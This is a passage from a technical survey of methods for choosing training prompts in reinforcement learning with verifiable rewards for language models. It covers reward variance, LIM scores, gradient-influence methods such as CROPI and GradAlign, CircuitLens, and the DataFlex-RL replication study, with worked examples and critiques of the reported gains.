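Training on the new pair raised AIME pass@8 by less than a point, from 21.5 for the untrained model to 22.2. The main claim is based on a comparison with the high-variance pair, which lowered the score to 16.8. On MATH500, the high-variance pair had the higher pass@1. With ordinary GRPO, the easy and hard prompts did no better than π1 and π2 on AIME and much worse on MATH500, so the pairing alone does not explain the improvement.

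The new weighting shouldn't explain it either. Replacing rewards of 1 and 0 with +1 and −λ multiplies both the distances from the group mean and the standard deviation by 1 + λ, so the factor cancels when GRPO divides one by the other. *Beyond Variance* acknowledges this for the ideal case in an appendix and attributes the remaining effect to a small constant that prevents division by zero. That constant is 10⁻⁶, while the standard deviation of any mixed group of eight is at least 0.33 even before the weighting, so the advantages change by a few parts in a million.

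Runs with different values of λ therefore nearly repeat the same experiment, and they show how much results vary by chance. Pass@1 on AMC 2023 was 48.0% with λ = 100 and 41.0% with λ = 200. On AIME pass@8, the four weighted runs all scored between 20.3% and 22.2%, well above the 16.3% of ordinary GRPO, so the weighted and ordinary versions of the code may also differ in some way the paper does not describe.

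The additional pairs are stronger evidence. Training on four pairs of one easy and one hard prompt gave AIME pass@8 scores between 22.2 and 27.7, while three pairs of high-variance prompts gave scores between 16.2 and 17.1. The best easy-hard pair came close to training on all 1,209 prompts. However, all four easy-hard pairs used Weighted GRPO and took their hard prompt from AIME 2025, the same contest as the test, and the high-variance pairs did neither. The easy prompts ranked 60th, 682nd, 1033rd and 1209th by historical variance, which is further evidence that a low rank does not make a prompt a poor choice.

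Relying on rare events also has a drawback that the individual advantages don't show. At a pass rate of 1/8 or 7/8, about a third of groups are unanimous and contribute nothing through the reward. A group with one exception has a mean absolute advantage of 0.66, compared with 1 for an even split. Pairing extreme prompts therefore gives up some signal to gain a different kind.

Reward variance, p(1 − p), is the same for a hard prompt with a pass rate p of 1/8 and an easy one with a pass rate of 7/8. It is still an open question whether a mixture of the two trains a model better than two prompts of medium difficulty. A fair test would draw all the prompts from one source, use the same training code and repeat each run with several random seeds.

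## Scoring prompts by learning impact

Reward variance limits how much a prompt can change the model, but it doesn't show whether the change helps on other problems. Two methods are meant to measure impact more directly. Learning Impact Measurement (LIM) compares a prompt's reward curve with the average curve of its training set. Influence scores compare the direction of a prompt's gradient with the direction that would improve performance on a chosen set of problems.

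### Resemblance to the average curve

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, analysed training on 8,523 MATH problems of difficulty levels 3 to 5. For each prompt they recorded the reward in every epoch, and they scored the prompt by how closely its curve followed the average:

LIM = 1 − Σₖ (rₖ − aₖ)² / Σₖ (1 − aₖ)²

Here rₖ is the prompt's reward in epoch k and aₖ is the average reward of all prompts in that epoch. The numerator is the squared distance between the prompt's reward curve and the average curve. The denominator is the squared distance between the average curve and a curve with perfect reward in every epoch. Dividing by it puts prompts from easy and hard training sets on a common scale.

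Suppose the average rewards over four epochs are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The denominator is 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.65. Five prompts would then score as follows:

| Rewards in the four epochs | Squared distance from the average | LIM score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (always solved) | 0.65 | 0 |
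| 0, 0, 0, 0 (never solved) | 1.65 | −1.54 |

The example uses rewards between 0 and 1, whereas Li and colleagues gave 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the correct format and −1 for a badly formatted answer. If every wrong answer is in the correct format, both scales give the same scores, because changing the scale multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor.

The model makes no progress on the prompt in the second row, yet that prompt scores 0.86. On the prompt in the third row, the model improves by exactly as much as on the average prompt, in the same steps, but the score is almost zero because the whole curve lies 0.4 lower. LIM therefore depends at least as much on the level of a prompt's pass rate as on the shape of its learning curve. Li and colleagues kept prompts that scored above 0.6. In the example, this threshold admits any prompt whose reward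 stays within about 0.25 of the average (as a root mean square), whether or not the reward rises.

This threshold left 1,389 prompts. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them with PPO and compared the result with training on the full set, a random subset of the same size, and LINEAR, a subset chosen for steady improvement across epochs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training prompts | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | Average |
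|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 40.5 |
| All 8,523 | 32.5 | 76.6 | 61.9 | 57.0 |
| 1,389 chosen by LIM | 32.5 | 78.0 | 63.8 | 58.1 |
| 1,138 chosen by LINEAR | 28.3 | 74.6 | 61.9 | 54.9 |
| 1,389 at random | 25.8 | 66.0 | 56.3 | 49.4 |

The selected subset's lead over the full set is only seven MATH500 questions and three of 160 attempts at AMC problems, so the two seem to have done equally well. Its lead over the random subset is much larger, at sixty MATH500 questions, but the random run's score is oddly low. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on the sail problem alone and reached 79.2% on MATH500, though they used a different algorithm and picked the checkpoint by its test scores. It seems unlikely that 1,389 random competition problems are less useful for training than that one problem. Something besides the choice of prompts may have lowered the random run's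 score, and repeating the run with a few other random draws would help to settle that.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with a simple pass-rate filter. When the average reward is in the middle range, LIM removes prompts that the model always or never solves, as such a filter would, while a random subset retains them. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of following the average curve from the benefit of dropping prompts with no signal. The same selection could also explain why the training reward rose faster on the LIM subset and came close to 1, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the model was using these prompts effectively.

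A more fundamental problem is that a prompt can resemble the average without causing any learning. Suppose we leave one prompt out of training and only test the model on it once per epoch. If the other prompts teach the model to solve it at the usual pace, the prompt gets a LIM score near 1, although its marginal value in that run is zero. This happens because the formula uses only the rewards, and the rewards on a prompt reflect everything the model has learned so far, including from other prompts.

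LIM also needs reward curves from an earlier run on all the prompts, so using it the first time takes more compute than ordinary training. The scores could make up for the extra compute if they carried over to other models, but the main comparison covers only one model.

### Influence as a predicted gain

An influence score starts from a prediction about a single update. Write J(θ; v) for the expected reward of a model with weights θ on a target problem v, which for right-or-wrong rewards is its pass rate. Let g be the gradient from a training prompt and h the gradient of J(θ; v), each with one number per weight. If the update changes the weights by ηg, where η is the learning rate, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

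J(θ + ηg; v) ≈ J(θ; v) + η (g · h)

The inner product g · h is the prompt's influence on v. A positive value predicts that training on the prompt will raise the target's pass rate, and a negative value predicts a fall. Zhu and colleagues derive their score this way, following TracIn, a method for supervised learning.

Two prompts with the same pass rate, and therefore the same reward variance, can move a target's pass rate in opposite directions. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient is (2, 1) for prompt A, (2, −3) for prompt B and (1, 1) for the target. The influence of A is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, and that of B is 2 × 1 − 3 × 1 = −1. At a learning rate of 0.01, one step on A should raise the target's pass rate by 3 percentage points, and one step on B should lower it by 1. Selecting the prompt with the longer gradient would lead to choosing B, whose gradient has length 3.6,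 compared with 2.2 for A.

B can be more useful than A for a different target, however. For a target with gradient (1, −1), B's influence is 5 and A's is 1. Most of the work described here takes its target problems from the benchmark that the model is meant to do well on.

### Making the score affordable

Exact influence scores would require fresh rollouts and a full gradient for every prompt at every step. Zhu and colleagues' method, CROPI (Curriculum RL with Off-Policy Influence guidance), uses a series of approximations instead.

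Before training starts, the initial model writes several responses to each of about 47,000 prompts, and CROPI stores them with their rewards. To score a prompt later, CROPI computes how the current model's weights should change to make the good stored responses more likely and the bad ones less likely. The current model assigns different probabilities to those responses than the initial model did, so the calculation has to correct for the mismatch. An exact correction multiplies together, for every token in a response, the ratio of the token's current probability to its original one. That product is unstable. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000. CROPI instead weights each token by its own ratio, which is tolerable as long as the two models remain similar. Zhu and colleagues note that the estimated KL divergence from the initial model usually stays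 below 0.1 in this kind of training.

The stored rewards also stay fixed. If the initial model solved a prompt every time or never, all its stored advantages are zero and CROPI can never compute a gradient for it. With the smallest model, only about 19,000 of the 47,000 prompts remained to be scored. A problem that the initial model never solved therefore cannot enter the curriculum when the model becomes able to solve it, which is when fresh rollouts would begin to raise its score.

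At two bytes per number, one gradient of a 1.5-billion-parameter model takes about 3 gigabytes, so 19,000 of them would take 57 terabytes. CROPI compresses each gradient by random projection, which multiplies it by a matrix of random numbers to get a much shorter vector. In theory this roughly preserves inner products, but when Zhu and colleagues projected the full gradients of 50 prompts, the lists of each prompt's most similar neighbours before and after projection agreed only about 13% of the time, close to chance. When they first discarded a random 90% of the coordinates, agreement rose to nearly 80%. They suspect that the projection amplifies rounding errors from 16-bit arithmetic and that discarding coordinates removes much of this noise. In their training runs, they kept only 1% of the coordinates.

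Next, CROPI divides each gradient by its magnitude and uses the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. This keeps response length and pass rate from affecting the score through the gradient's magnitude, but it can change the ranking. A prompt C with gradient (6, −2) has an influence of 4 on the target (1, 1), more than A's 3, but its cosine is 0.45 and A's is 0.95. By the Taylor formula, one plain gradient step on C would help more. Prompt A has the higher cosine because a larger share of its gradient points in the target direction, so the score no longer measures the size of the predicted gain.

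The target is the average gradient over a validation set of up to 100 problems per benchmark. When there are several benchmarks, CROPI ranks the prompts separately for each one and sums the reciprocals of each prompt's ranks. A prompt ranked first for one benchmark and 5,000th for another scores 1 + 1/5,000, or about 1.0, while a prompt ranked third for both scores 0.67. The rule therefore favours prompts that are very good for one benchmark over prompts that are moderately good for all of them.

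Finally, CROPI selects the highest-scoring tenth of the prompts, trains on them with GRPO for 100 or 200 steps, and scores the whole pool again with the updated model. The scores stay fixed during those steps while the model's weights change.

### What the speed-up consists of

Zhu and colleagues report that, on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, CROPI needed 2.66 times fewer steps than training on the full dataset to reach the same accuracy on the targeted benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Each stage used 10% of the data, but every step still generated rollouts for 128 prompts, so a 200-step stage went through its roughly 4,700 prompts more than five times. The speed-up comes entirely from needing fewer steps. Scoring took 1.2 hours per stage, in addition to 5.2 hours of training, which reduces the speed-up to 2.16 times when measured in hours.

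CROPI improved accuracy only slightly, despite the speed-up. After 24 hours, it had reached 69.9% on the targeted benchmarks, compared with 69.3% for ordinary GRPO. Over 2,000 steps, CROPI's best score was 71.1%, at step 1,130, and GRPO's was 70.2%, at step 1,790. When a learning curve is nearly flat, a lead of less than a point can correspond to hundreds of steps.

The next table gives smoothed accuracy in per cent after 1,000 steps. The untargeted benchmarks are Gaokao 2023, AMC 2023, OlympiadBench and AIME 2024.

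| Prompts used | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 64.2 | 25.7 |
| Full dataset, GRPO | 69.4 | 27.1 |
| Dynamic sampling | 66.1 | 23.0 |
| Highest p(1 − p), chosen once | 69.1 | 26.5 |
| Pass-rate filter, chosen once | 69.3 | 27.9 |
| Influence, chosen once | 68.7 | 26.3 |
| Random tenth, rechosen each stage | 68.0 | – |
| Influence, rechosen each stage (CROPI) | 70.3 | 29.6 |

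CROPI has the highest scores, but unlike the variance and pass-rate baselines, it both selects prompts by influence and reselects them during training. When Zhu and colleagues selected prompts by influence only once, the results were slightly worse than with either baseline. Reselection alone doesn't explain CROPI's advantage either, since choosing a new random tenth of the prompts at each stage scored 2.2 points lower than CROPI. The missing comparison is a pass-rate selector updated every 200 steps, which would need new rollouts or one of the predictors from the previous section. Without it, the results support influence combined with reselection over both full-data training and random reselection, but they do not show that influence is a better criterion than pass rate.

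CROPI also used information that the other methods did not, because its validation problems came from the targeted benchmarks' own test sets. Zhu and colleagues excluded those problems from the reported scores, but using them for selection could still have given CROPI an advantage on the targeted tests. The untargeted results partly ease this concern, since CROPI was slightly behind the full dataset at step 500 (26.4% against 27.0%) but ahead after 1,000 steps. On the 7-billion-parameter model, CROPI finished 1.2 points ahead of the full dataset on targeted tests and 2.9 points ahead on the others. On the distilled model, it gained 0.8 points on targeted tests and was level on the others.

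With GSM8K as the target, 71 of the 100 highest-scoring prompts came from GSM8K's own training set at the start, and 99 did by step 800. High-scoring prompts were also closer in meaning to the validation problems, as measured by a text-embedding model, and more similar to one another. Part of the benefit may therefore come from finding problems that resemble the validation problems, and a text search that takes little compute could find many of those too. The next section discusses whether such similar prompts duplicate one another's effect.

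For the MATH target, the current model's pass rate on CROPI's top 100 prompts rose from 75% to 87% during training, while the initial model's pass rate on the same selections fell from 75% to about 53%. CROPI shifted to problems that were harder for the initial model, but the current model could already solve most of them when they were selected. A prompt with an 87% pass rate has less than half the reward variance of one at 50%, so a variance score would have ranked it well below the top.

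### Checking the stored rollouts

Because the scores depend on old responses, Zhu and colleagues compared gradients from stored and fresh rollouts. They used the step-200 checkpoint and 50 problems that both it and the initial model solved in some but not all of eight attempts. For 40 of the 50, the cosine between the two gradients was above 0.6.

A cosine of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees. That is close for vectors with more than a billion dimensions, where two random directions would be almost perpendicular. But CROPI has to rank prompts, which is more demanding. Zhu and colleagues used each set of gradients to list the 10% of problems most similar to each problem, and the two lists agreed on only 28.8%, compared with about 10% by chance.

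That figure may overstate or understate the problem with stored rollouts. A gradient from eight rollouts is noisy, and two sets of fresh rollouts would also disagree, so using stored rollouts doesn't account for all of the mismatch. CROPI's score also compares each prompt with an average over many validation problems, which should be steadier than a comparison between single prompts. But step 200 is early in a 1,000-step run, and the test left out every problem on which only one of the two models had mixed results. Agreement may well be worse later in training, when the model has moved further from the one that wrote the responses.

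### Influence with fresh rollouts

In *GradAlign*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) avoid stored responses because a model can develop behaviour during training that old responses do not contain. In each round, their method generates 16 fresh rollouts for each of 5,120 candidate prompts and up to 200 validation problems. It selects the quarter of candidates whose gradients have the highest cosine similarity with the validation gradient, and trains on them with 128 rollouts each. They estimate that this adds about 65% to training compute.

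The Taylor argument concerns the gradient of the pass rate, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Yang and colleagues close this gap by proving that with right-or-wrong rewards, the division changes the expected length of a prompt's gradient but not its direction. For any number of right answers in a mixed group, the expected update is a positive multiple of the same vector, which is the average direction of right answers minus the average direction of wrong ones. Dividing by the standard deviation changes only the multiple. With partial credit, the direction can change too, and the paper gives a counterexample.

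The most instructive GradAlign experiment compares selecting prompts by gradient direction with selecting them by reward variance. For half of the training prompts, the reward was replaced with a coin toss. These corrupted prompts have the highest possible reward variance but an expected gradient of zero, as the previous section explained. They made up 82% of the first selection when prompts were chosen for pass rates near 50%, against 18% with GradAlign. After 100 steps, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 44.4% on AMC and AIME problems with GradAlign, 37.2% with random selection and 15.2% with pass-rate selection.

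This test is close to the worst case for variance-based selection. On a large collection of problems from the web, without deliberate corruption, GradAlign averaged 47.1% over several benchmarks, compared with 45.0% for random selection and 44.3% for the pass-rate selector. A third experiment targeted the Countdown number game, which made up 12% of a mixed pool. GradAlign filled 93% of its first selection with Countdown problems and reached 34.0%, compared with 10.4% for random selection. Someone who knew the source of each problem could have made almost the same selection without gradients, but web collections often lack source labels.

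The validation set can be small. Ten Countdown problems worked almost as well as a hundred (32.7% versus 34.0%). But the set has to represent the task, and Yang and colleagues warn that a poorly matched one would lead to selecting the wrong problems. Training directly on the validation problems improved performance on those problems but carried over less well to the test than using them to guide selection.

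An outside comparison found smaller benefits. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, trained Gemma-3-1B-IT on GSM8K with five random seeds per method. Ordinary GRPO averaged 48.3%, GradAlign 48.8%, and LearnAlign, which compares training prompts with each other rather than with a validation set, 50.1%. Removing a random 5% of rollouts gave 52.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points between seeds. GRPO raised the untrained model's score by only one point, so this setting left little for prompt selection to improve. The result from random removal also shows how far chance can move such scores.

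Jia and colleagues' own method scored higher, at 54.8%. It judges individual rollouts and needs no validation set, because it compares each rollout's gradient with the average gradient of the current batch and drops rollouts whose gradients point against that average. This relies on most of the batch pointing in the right direction. The average also includes the rollout's own gradient, which can keep a harmful rollout from being dropped. If A and B from the toy example were the only two rollouts in a batch, B's score would be the average of its inner products with A and with itself, (1 + 13)/2 = 7, so the method would keep B even when the target is (1, 1). A variant that leaves out the rollout's own gradient avoids this problem, but scored slightly lower on GSM8K, at 54.2%.

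*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses approximate attribution to filter the rollouts that PPO trains on, and reports better results than standard PPO on several kinds of reasoning task. In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) score prompts using the model's attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) instead of its gradients. They identified 46 heads that matter for reasoning, and scored each prompt by how strongly it engages them in one pass through the untrained model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the tenth of prompts with the weakest engagement beat random selection by 1.6 to 2.9 points on three benchmarks of medium difficulty. The tenth with the strongest engagement gained less, though one would expect it to be best. Chen and colleagues conclude that the best selection depends on the training regime, and they criticise scores based on reward curves, such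 as LIM, for treating value as a fixed property of the problem.

### What first-order influence leaves out

The Taylor formula describes one small step, so it leaves out the step's indirect effect through later rollouts. Suppose that training on A raises the pass rate on a much harder prompt from 1% to 10%. With groups of eight, the harder prompt's chance of producing a usable comparison rises from 8% to 57%. Much of A's value may lie in making that prompt trainable, but A's influence score at the time of the update doesn't include this effect.

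Rege (2026) makes the omission precise in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* by separating two questions about a past update. The first is how the final model would differ if the learner had skipped the update and then trained on the same later data. The second is how it would differ if the learner had skipped the update and then collected its own later data. The two answers are the same for a fixed dataset. When the learner generates its own data, the second answer includes an extra term, which is the change in the probability of each possible future multiplied by how good the final model would be in that future.

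The extra term can change whether an update counts as helpful or harmful. Rege proves this for a problem with two rounds and two actions, where an update looks harmful on the recorded data but helps once the learner can act differently. He explains that the update leads the learner to more useful data in the next round, which a fixed record cannot show. He also proves that, in general, information about the learner's behaviour on fixed records is not enough to recover the update's value when the learner can act differently. That value can be recovered if the learner affects its future data only through its own choices, made with known probabilities. RLVR on a fixed set of prompts comes close to this condition, because the model writes the rollouts and an unchanging program marks them. But Rege classes CROPI as a surrogate based on old data, not as an estimate of this value.

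In the same two-action model, the gap between the two answers shrinks with the square of the learning rate if the learning rate is small enough and the learner never becomes nearly certain of its choice. The second condition is doubtful for language models, which are nearly certain of many of their tokens. Liu and colleagues give a related bound, in which the relative error from ignoring changes in later data grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rounds. They assume that the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the time since the update, and they add that the feedback through later data may not always be the smaller effect.

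Even on fixed data, later updates amplify an early update's effect in some directions and shrink it in others, depending on the curvature of the loss. TracIn, the method behind CROPI's formula, doesn't account for this. In Liu and colleagues' tests on walking robots, its rank correlations were 0.055 and 0.138, compared with about 0.19 and 0.22 for estimates that track the effect through later updates. Even the higher correlations are weak, but a weak score can be useful for filtering thousands of samples at once. Filtering by the better estimate cut the rollouts needed to match standard training by 43% on average over six simulated tasks.

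Zhu and colleagues' derivation also assumes that the weights move exactly along the gradient. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, instead rescales the change to each weight by the size of its recent gradients, and its first step moves every weight by about the same amount. The step for A would then point along (1, 1) and the step for B along (1, −1). Their inner products with the target would be 2 and 0, so B would be harmless instead of harmful.

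A direct way to test an attribution method is to plant a cause and check whether the method finds it. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) ran this test with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. During the first 200 of 1,000 steps, some of the rollouts that contained a particular nonsense word received a bonus reward. Gradient scores aimed at producing that word found the rewarded rollouts with a precision of about 40%, compared with 9% by chance. However, ranking training steps by gradient size alone, with no target, gave between 39% and 42%, and matched or beat the best targeted score in two of three runs. The bonus had created reward variance in groups that would otherwise have had none, which made their gradients larger.

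CROPI's cosine removes the length of the gradient, but Nautiyal's targeted scores also included a cosine, and it did no better. Those scores treated all the rollouts in a step as one, so they could at best find the right steps. Nautiyal also scored rollouts one by one, controlling for how probable each text was, and the results varied by run. The cosine score correctly ranked a rollout with a planted word above one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time in the three runs, where chance is 50%. The second run's 62% fell to 53% on new rollouts from the same model, with no further training. This test used a planted word and single rollouts. A prompt's score averages over several rollouts, so it may be steadier. Zhu et al. and Yang et al. judge their scores by how well the model does after training on the selected prompts. Neither comparison removes individual prompts and retrains, which would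 be needed to support a claim about a prompt's causal effect.

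## Whether the scores predict training results

A prompt score is worth computing if training on high-scoring prompts gives a better model than training on random ones, or an equally good model sooner. Almost every comparison in the last two sections came from a paper introducing the scoring method that won. Liang and colleagues instead built a common testing platform for DataFlex-RL, ran methods mostly from other groups on it, and found no reliable winner.

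### Thirteen configurations with twelve seeds each

The study covers 591 training runs. In the main part, the researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B under 13 configurations with 12 random seeds each, for a total of 156 runs. Every run lasted 300 steps, used five rollouts per prompt and drew on the same 15,000 prompts, split equally between mathematics, logic puzzles and multiple-choice science questions. A run's score is its average over 12 benchmarks, with equal weight for each of the three subjects.

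Ordinary GRPO with uniform sampling raised this score from 42.01% to 49.77%. The model learned a good deal, and a better choice of data could have increased that gain. The researchers compared uniform sampling with eight other methods, four that discard some rollouts and four that give some rollouts more weight. Each confidence interval below comes from 12 differences between runs with the same seed.

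| Method | What it does | Difference from uniform, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| difffilter | Keeps groups with two or three right answers out of five | +0.08 | −0.67 to 0.82 |
| maxvar | Keeps the half of each group whose rewards vary most | −0.58 | −1.39 to 0.23 |
| gfpo | Keeps the three responses with the most reward per token | −0.90 | −1.87 to 0.08 |
| topk | Keeps the half of the batch with the largest advantages | −0.38 | −1.14 to 0.38 |
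| ar | Gives improbable tokens less weight | −0.28 | −1.15 to 0.60 |
| per | Gives large advantages more weight (square root) | −0.86 | −3.28 to 1.57 |
| softmax | Gives large advantages more weight (exponential) | −0.23 | −1.44 to 0.98 |
| diffband | Doubles the weight of responses with middling rewards | −0.02 | −0.61 to 0.57 |

All eight intervals include zero, and seven of the eight estimates are negative. Liang and colleagues note that this does not prove the methods equivalent to uniform sampling. But the upper ends of the intervals are below one point for every method except per, so a large benefit in this setting is unlikely.

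Three other methods change the proportions of mathematics, logic and science during training. They scored 0.16 to 0.61 points higher than a fixed equal mixture, but again every interval includes zero. The uniform-sampling controls also use a fixed equal mixture and nominally follow the same recipe, yet they averaged 49.77%, compared with 49.00% for the fixed-mixture controls. This 0.77-point difference is larger than any of the three methods' gains, so all three scored below the uniform-sampling controls.

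Results on other models were no more consistent. On Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO gained 10.25 points, and the three selection methods that the researchers compared seed by seed (difffilter, maxvar and topk) all scored slightly below uniform sampling. Difffilter lost about 0.8 points on smaller Qwen models and gained 1.2 on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but each figure comes from three seeds, and results from so few can easily be misleading. In the main experiment, topk was the leading selection method over the first three seeds but fell below the baseline over all twelve.

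The choice of benchmarks also affects which method looks best. For nine configurations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers ranked the methods once by all 12 benchmarks and once by a summary of five mathematics tests and one science test. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33. This is weak evidence of a reversal, because two unrelated rankings of only nine methods would often have a correlation of that size. The mathematics-heavy summary also separated the best method from the worst by only 0.9 points, so its ranking may be mostly noise. The results do suggest that doing best on mathematics tests is little evidence of doing well on logic, which the shorter summary leaves out. Diffband, for example, had the best logic score of the nine and the worst science score.

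All eight selection and weighting methods in DataFlex-RL act after the model has generated its rollouts, so they cannot save any generation. Since unanimous groups add nothing anyway, difffilter's main additional effect is to drop groups with one or four right answers. The study does not test LIM, influence scores, one-prompt training, or predictors such as MoPPS and LEEPS. Its null result is therefore good evidence against the specific idea that, given the same rollouts, concentrating on those with the most signal yields a better final model. The study does not show whether a selector can reach the same result with fewer rollouts.

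### A score from the model's attention heads

To find the attention heads that CircuitLens uses for its score, Chen and colleagues switched off the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-Math-7B one at a time. They measured how much this raised the model's loss on 50 olympiad-style problems and on 50 trivial sums, then subtracted half of the second increase from the first. They did this in three rounds with different problems and removed one outlier that seemed essential to everything, which left 46 heads.

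To score a problem, the researchers took the peak response of each of these 46 heads across the problem's tokens and averaged the peaks. They corrected for length because longer problems tend to produce higher peaks. Scoring 17,186 problems took ten minutes because the method needs neither rollouts nor reference answers. The score is nearly unrelated to difficulty, explaining only 1.6% of the variation in the model's pass rate.

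The researchers trained on the highest-scoring tenth of the problems, the lowest-scoring tenth and random tenths, with five seeds each. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column repeats the comparison without the seed on which the lowest tenth did best.

| Benchmark | Random | Highest tenth | Lowest tenth | Lowest minus random | Without one seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.8 | 84.3 | 85.8 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
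| Minerva Math | 19.6 | 20.8 | 22.5 | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 36.8 | 37.5 | 38.4 | +1.6 | +1.0 |
| MATH500 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 68.6 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.5 | 16.6 | 14.9 | −1.6 | −1.3 |

In the table, the lowest tenth beats random selection only on the first three benchmarks. Its average advantage across all seven benchmarks that Chen and colleagues ran was 0.8 points. One unusually good run accounts for a third to a half of the gains on those three benchmarks, although the gains stay positive without it. With five seeds, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.0625 even if a method wins on all five, so the researchers report effect sizes without claiming significance.

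One control weakens the evidence for the score. When the researchers ranked problems by 46 randomly chosen heads and trained on the highest tenth, GSM8K accuracy reached 85.7%, about as high as with the best selection using the identified heads. Results with random heads varied more from seed to seed, which the researchers take as a sign that the identified heads give a steadier signal. They did not train on the lowest tenth according to random heads, which would have been the closest control for the best-performing selection.

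On a narrower pool the effect disappeared. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 8,523 competition problems from which the LIM study drew its subset. Here is accuracy in per cent after training on 1,389 problems from that pool, averaged over three seeds:

| Selection | MATH500 | GSM8K | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest engagement | 70.5 | 86.0 | 37.9 |
| Weakest engagement | 71.4 | 86.6 | 38.1 |
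| LIM subset | 70.9 | 85.4 | 38.0 |
| Random | 69.7 | 86.8 | 38.1 |

This comparison is also a partial replication of the LIM study, which reported a 12-point lead over a random subset on MATH500. With the same model but a different algorithm, the lead on MATH500 was 1.2 points, and the random subset did better on GSM8K. It now seems likely, as suspected earlier, that something other than the choice of prompts lowered the score of the original random run.

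The choice of pool mattered at least as much as which problems were selected from it. Training on random problems gave 86.8% on GSM8K with the narrow pool and 83.8% with the broad one. That 3-point gap is larger than the difference any selection method made within the broad pool on that test.

The researchers also report a reversal on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where training on the highest-scoring tenth of problems worked best. They suggest that the low-scoring problems were too hard for the smaller model and left it with too many groups in which every answer was wrong. The explanation is reasonable, but the reversal depends on one of the three seeds, which scored 68.8% on MATH500. The other two runs on the highest tenth averaged 63.7%, and random selection with the same two seeds averaged 64.0%. It is safer to conclude that selecting neither high- nor low-scoring problems helped reliably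 at this size.

Perhaps the most useful finding in CircuitLens is that a prompt set can give the model far more usable comparisons, and let it earn far more reward, with little improvement in test accuracy. Late in training, about 7% of the groups from the LIM subset had zero variance, compared with about 40% for random problems from the broad pool. The LIM subset also had by far the highest training reward, at 0.775. Yet it beat the random problems by only one or two points on four benchmarks and trailed them on AIME 2024. The lowest tenth had one of the lowest training rewards, 0.265, but the best GSM8K score. Across all the runs, the correlation between training reward and test accuracy was −0.18.

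### How gains and null results can both be right

Chance explains some of the disagreement. In DataFlex-RL, the confidence interval for uniform sampling implies a standard deviation of about 0.76 points between seeds. With that much noise, two runs of the same method differ by more than a point about a third of the time. If a researcher ran eight methods once each and none had any effect, the highest score would on average be 1.1 points above their shared true score. Many of the gains in the previous two sections are about this size.

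Baroian and Berger (2026) ran each configuration in *Prompt Replay* only once, a practice they call unhealthy but common. They cite a margin of error of about two points, which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* by repeating one large training run three times. Most reported advantages of one selector over another are smaller than two points.

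A more reliable design requires more runs but no new ideas. *Learn More with Less* (2026) describes a comparison of random selection with several classic selection rules, using five seeds and 5,000 MATH test problems. At 70% accuracy, a score's sampling error is about two percentage points on 500 problems and about 0.6 on 5,000.

Picking checkpoints by their test scores adds a bias on top of the noise. Wang and colleagues report two AIME 2024 scores for the same full-pool run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The run scored 25.8% at the checkpoint with the best average over six benchmarks and 34.6% at the checkpoint with the best AIME 2024 score. The difference of nearly nine points comes from the choice of checkpoint. A method with more saved checkpoints gains more from this practice.

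A selector can also speed up training without improving the final model. Khatri and colleagues describe the two effects with a curve fitted to accuracy on held-out problems:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting accuracy, C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose two recipes both start at 30% with a ceiling of 60% and B = 1, but one has a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours and the other 2,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the faster recipe leads by 45% to 40%. After 16,000, it leads by 58.2% to 56.7%. Two papers comparing these recipes could therefore correctly report gains of 5 points and 1.5 points, depending on how much compute they used.

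In Prompt Replay, Baroian and Berger keep a store of prompts that the model recently solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They fill up to three-quarters of each batch from this store, starting with the prompts closest to 50%, and the model writes new rollouts each time a prompt is reused. On Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, this reduced the number of all-wrong groups and raised benchmark accuracy faster at first, but accuracy then levelled off. In two of the three experiments, ordinary training ran for longer and levelled off about two points higher. The researchers attribute this to their settings, which reused the same prompts too often. They did not separate the benefit of favouring pass rates near 50% from the benefit of avoiding all-wrong groups.

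Larger experiments support the same conclusion. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RLVR experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and 53,000 mathematics problems. One of their filters permanently drops a prompt once the model has solved it at least 90% of the time. Another leaves unanimous groups out of the loss calculation. In early tests of about 4,000 GPU-hours, each filter raised the fitted ceiling. The researchers then combined their best choices into one recipe and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these variants reached a similar ceiling, and the choices mainly affected how quickly the model reached it.

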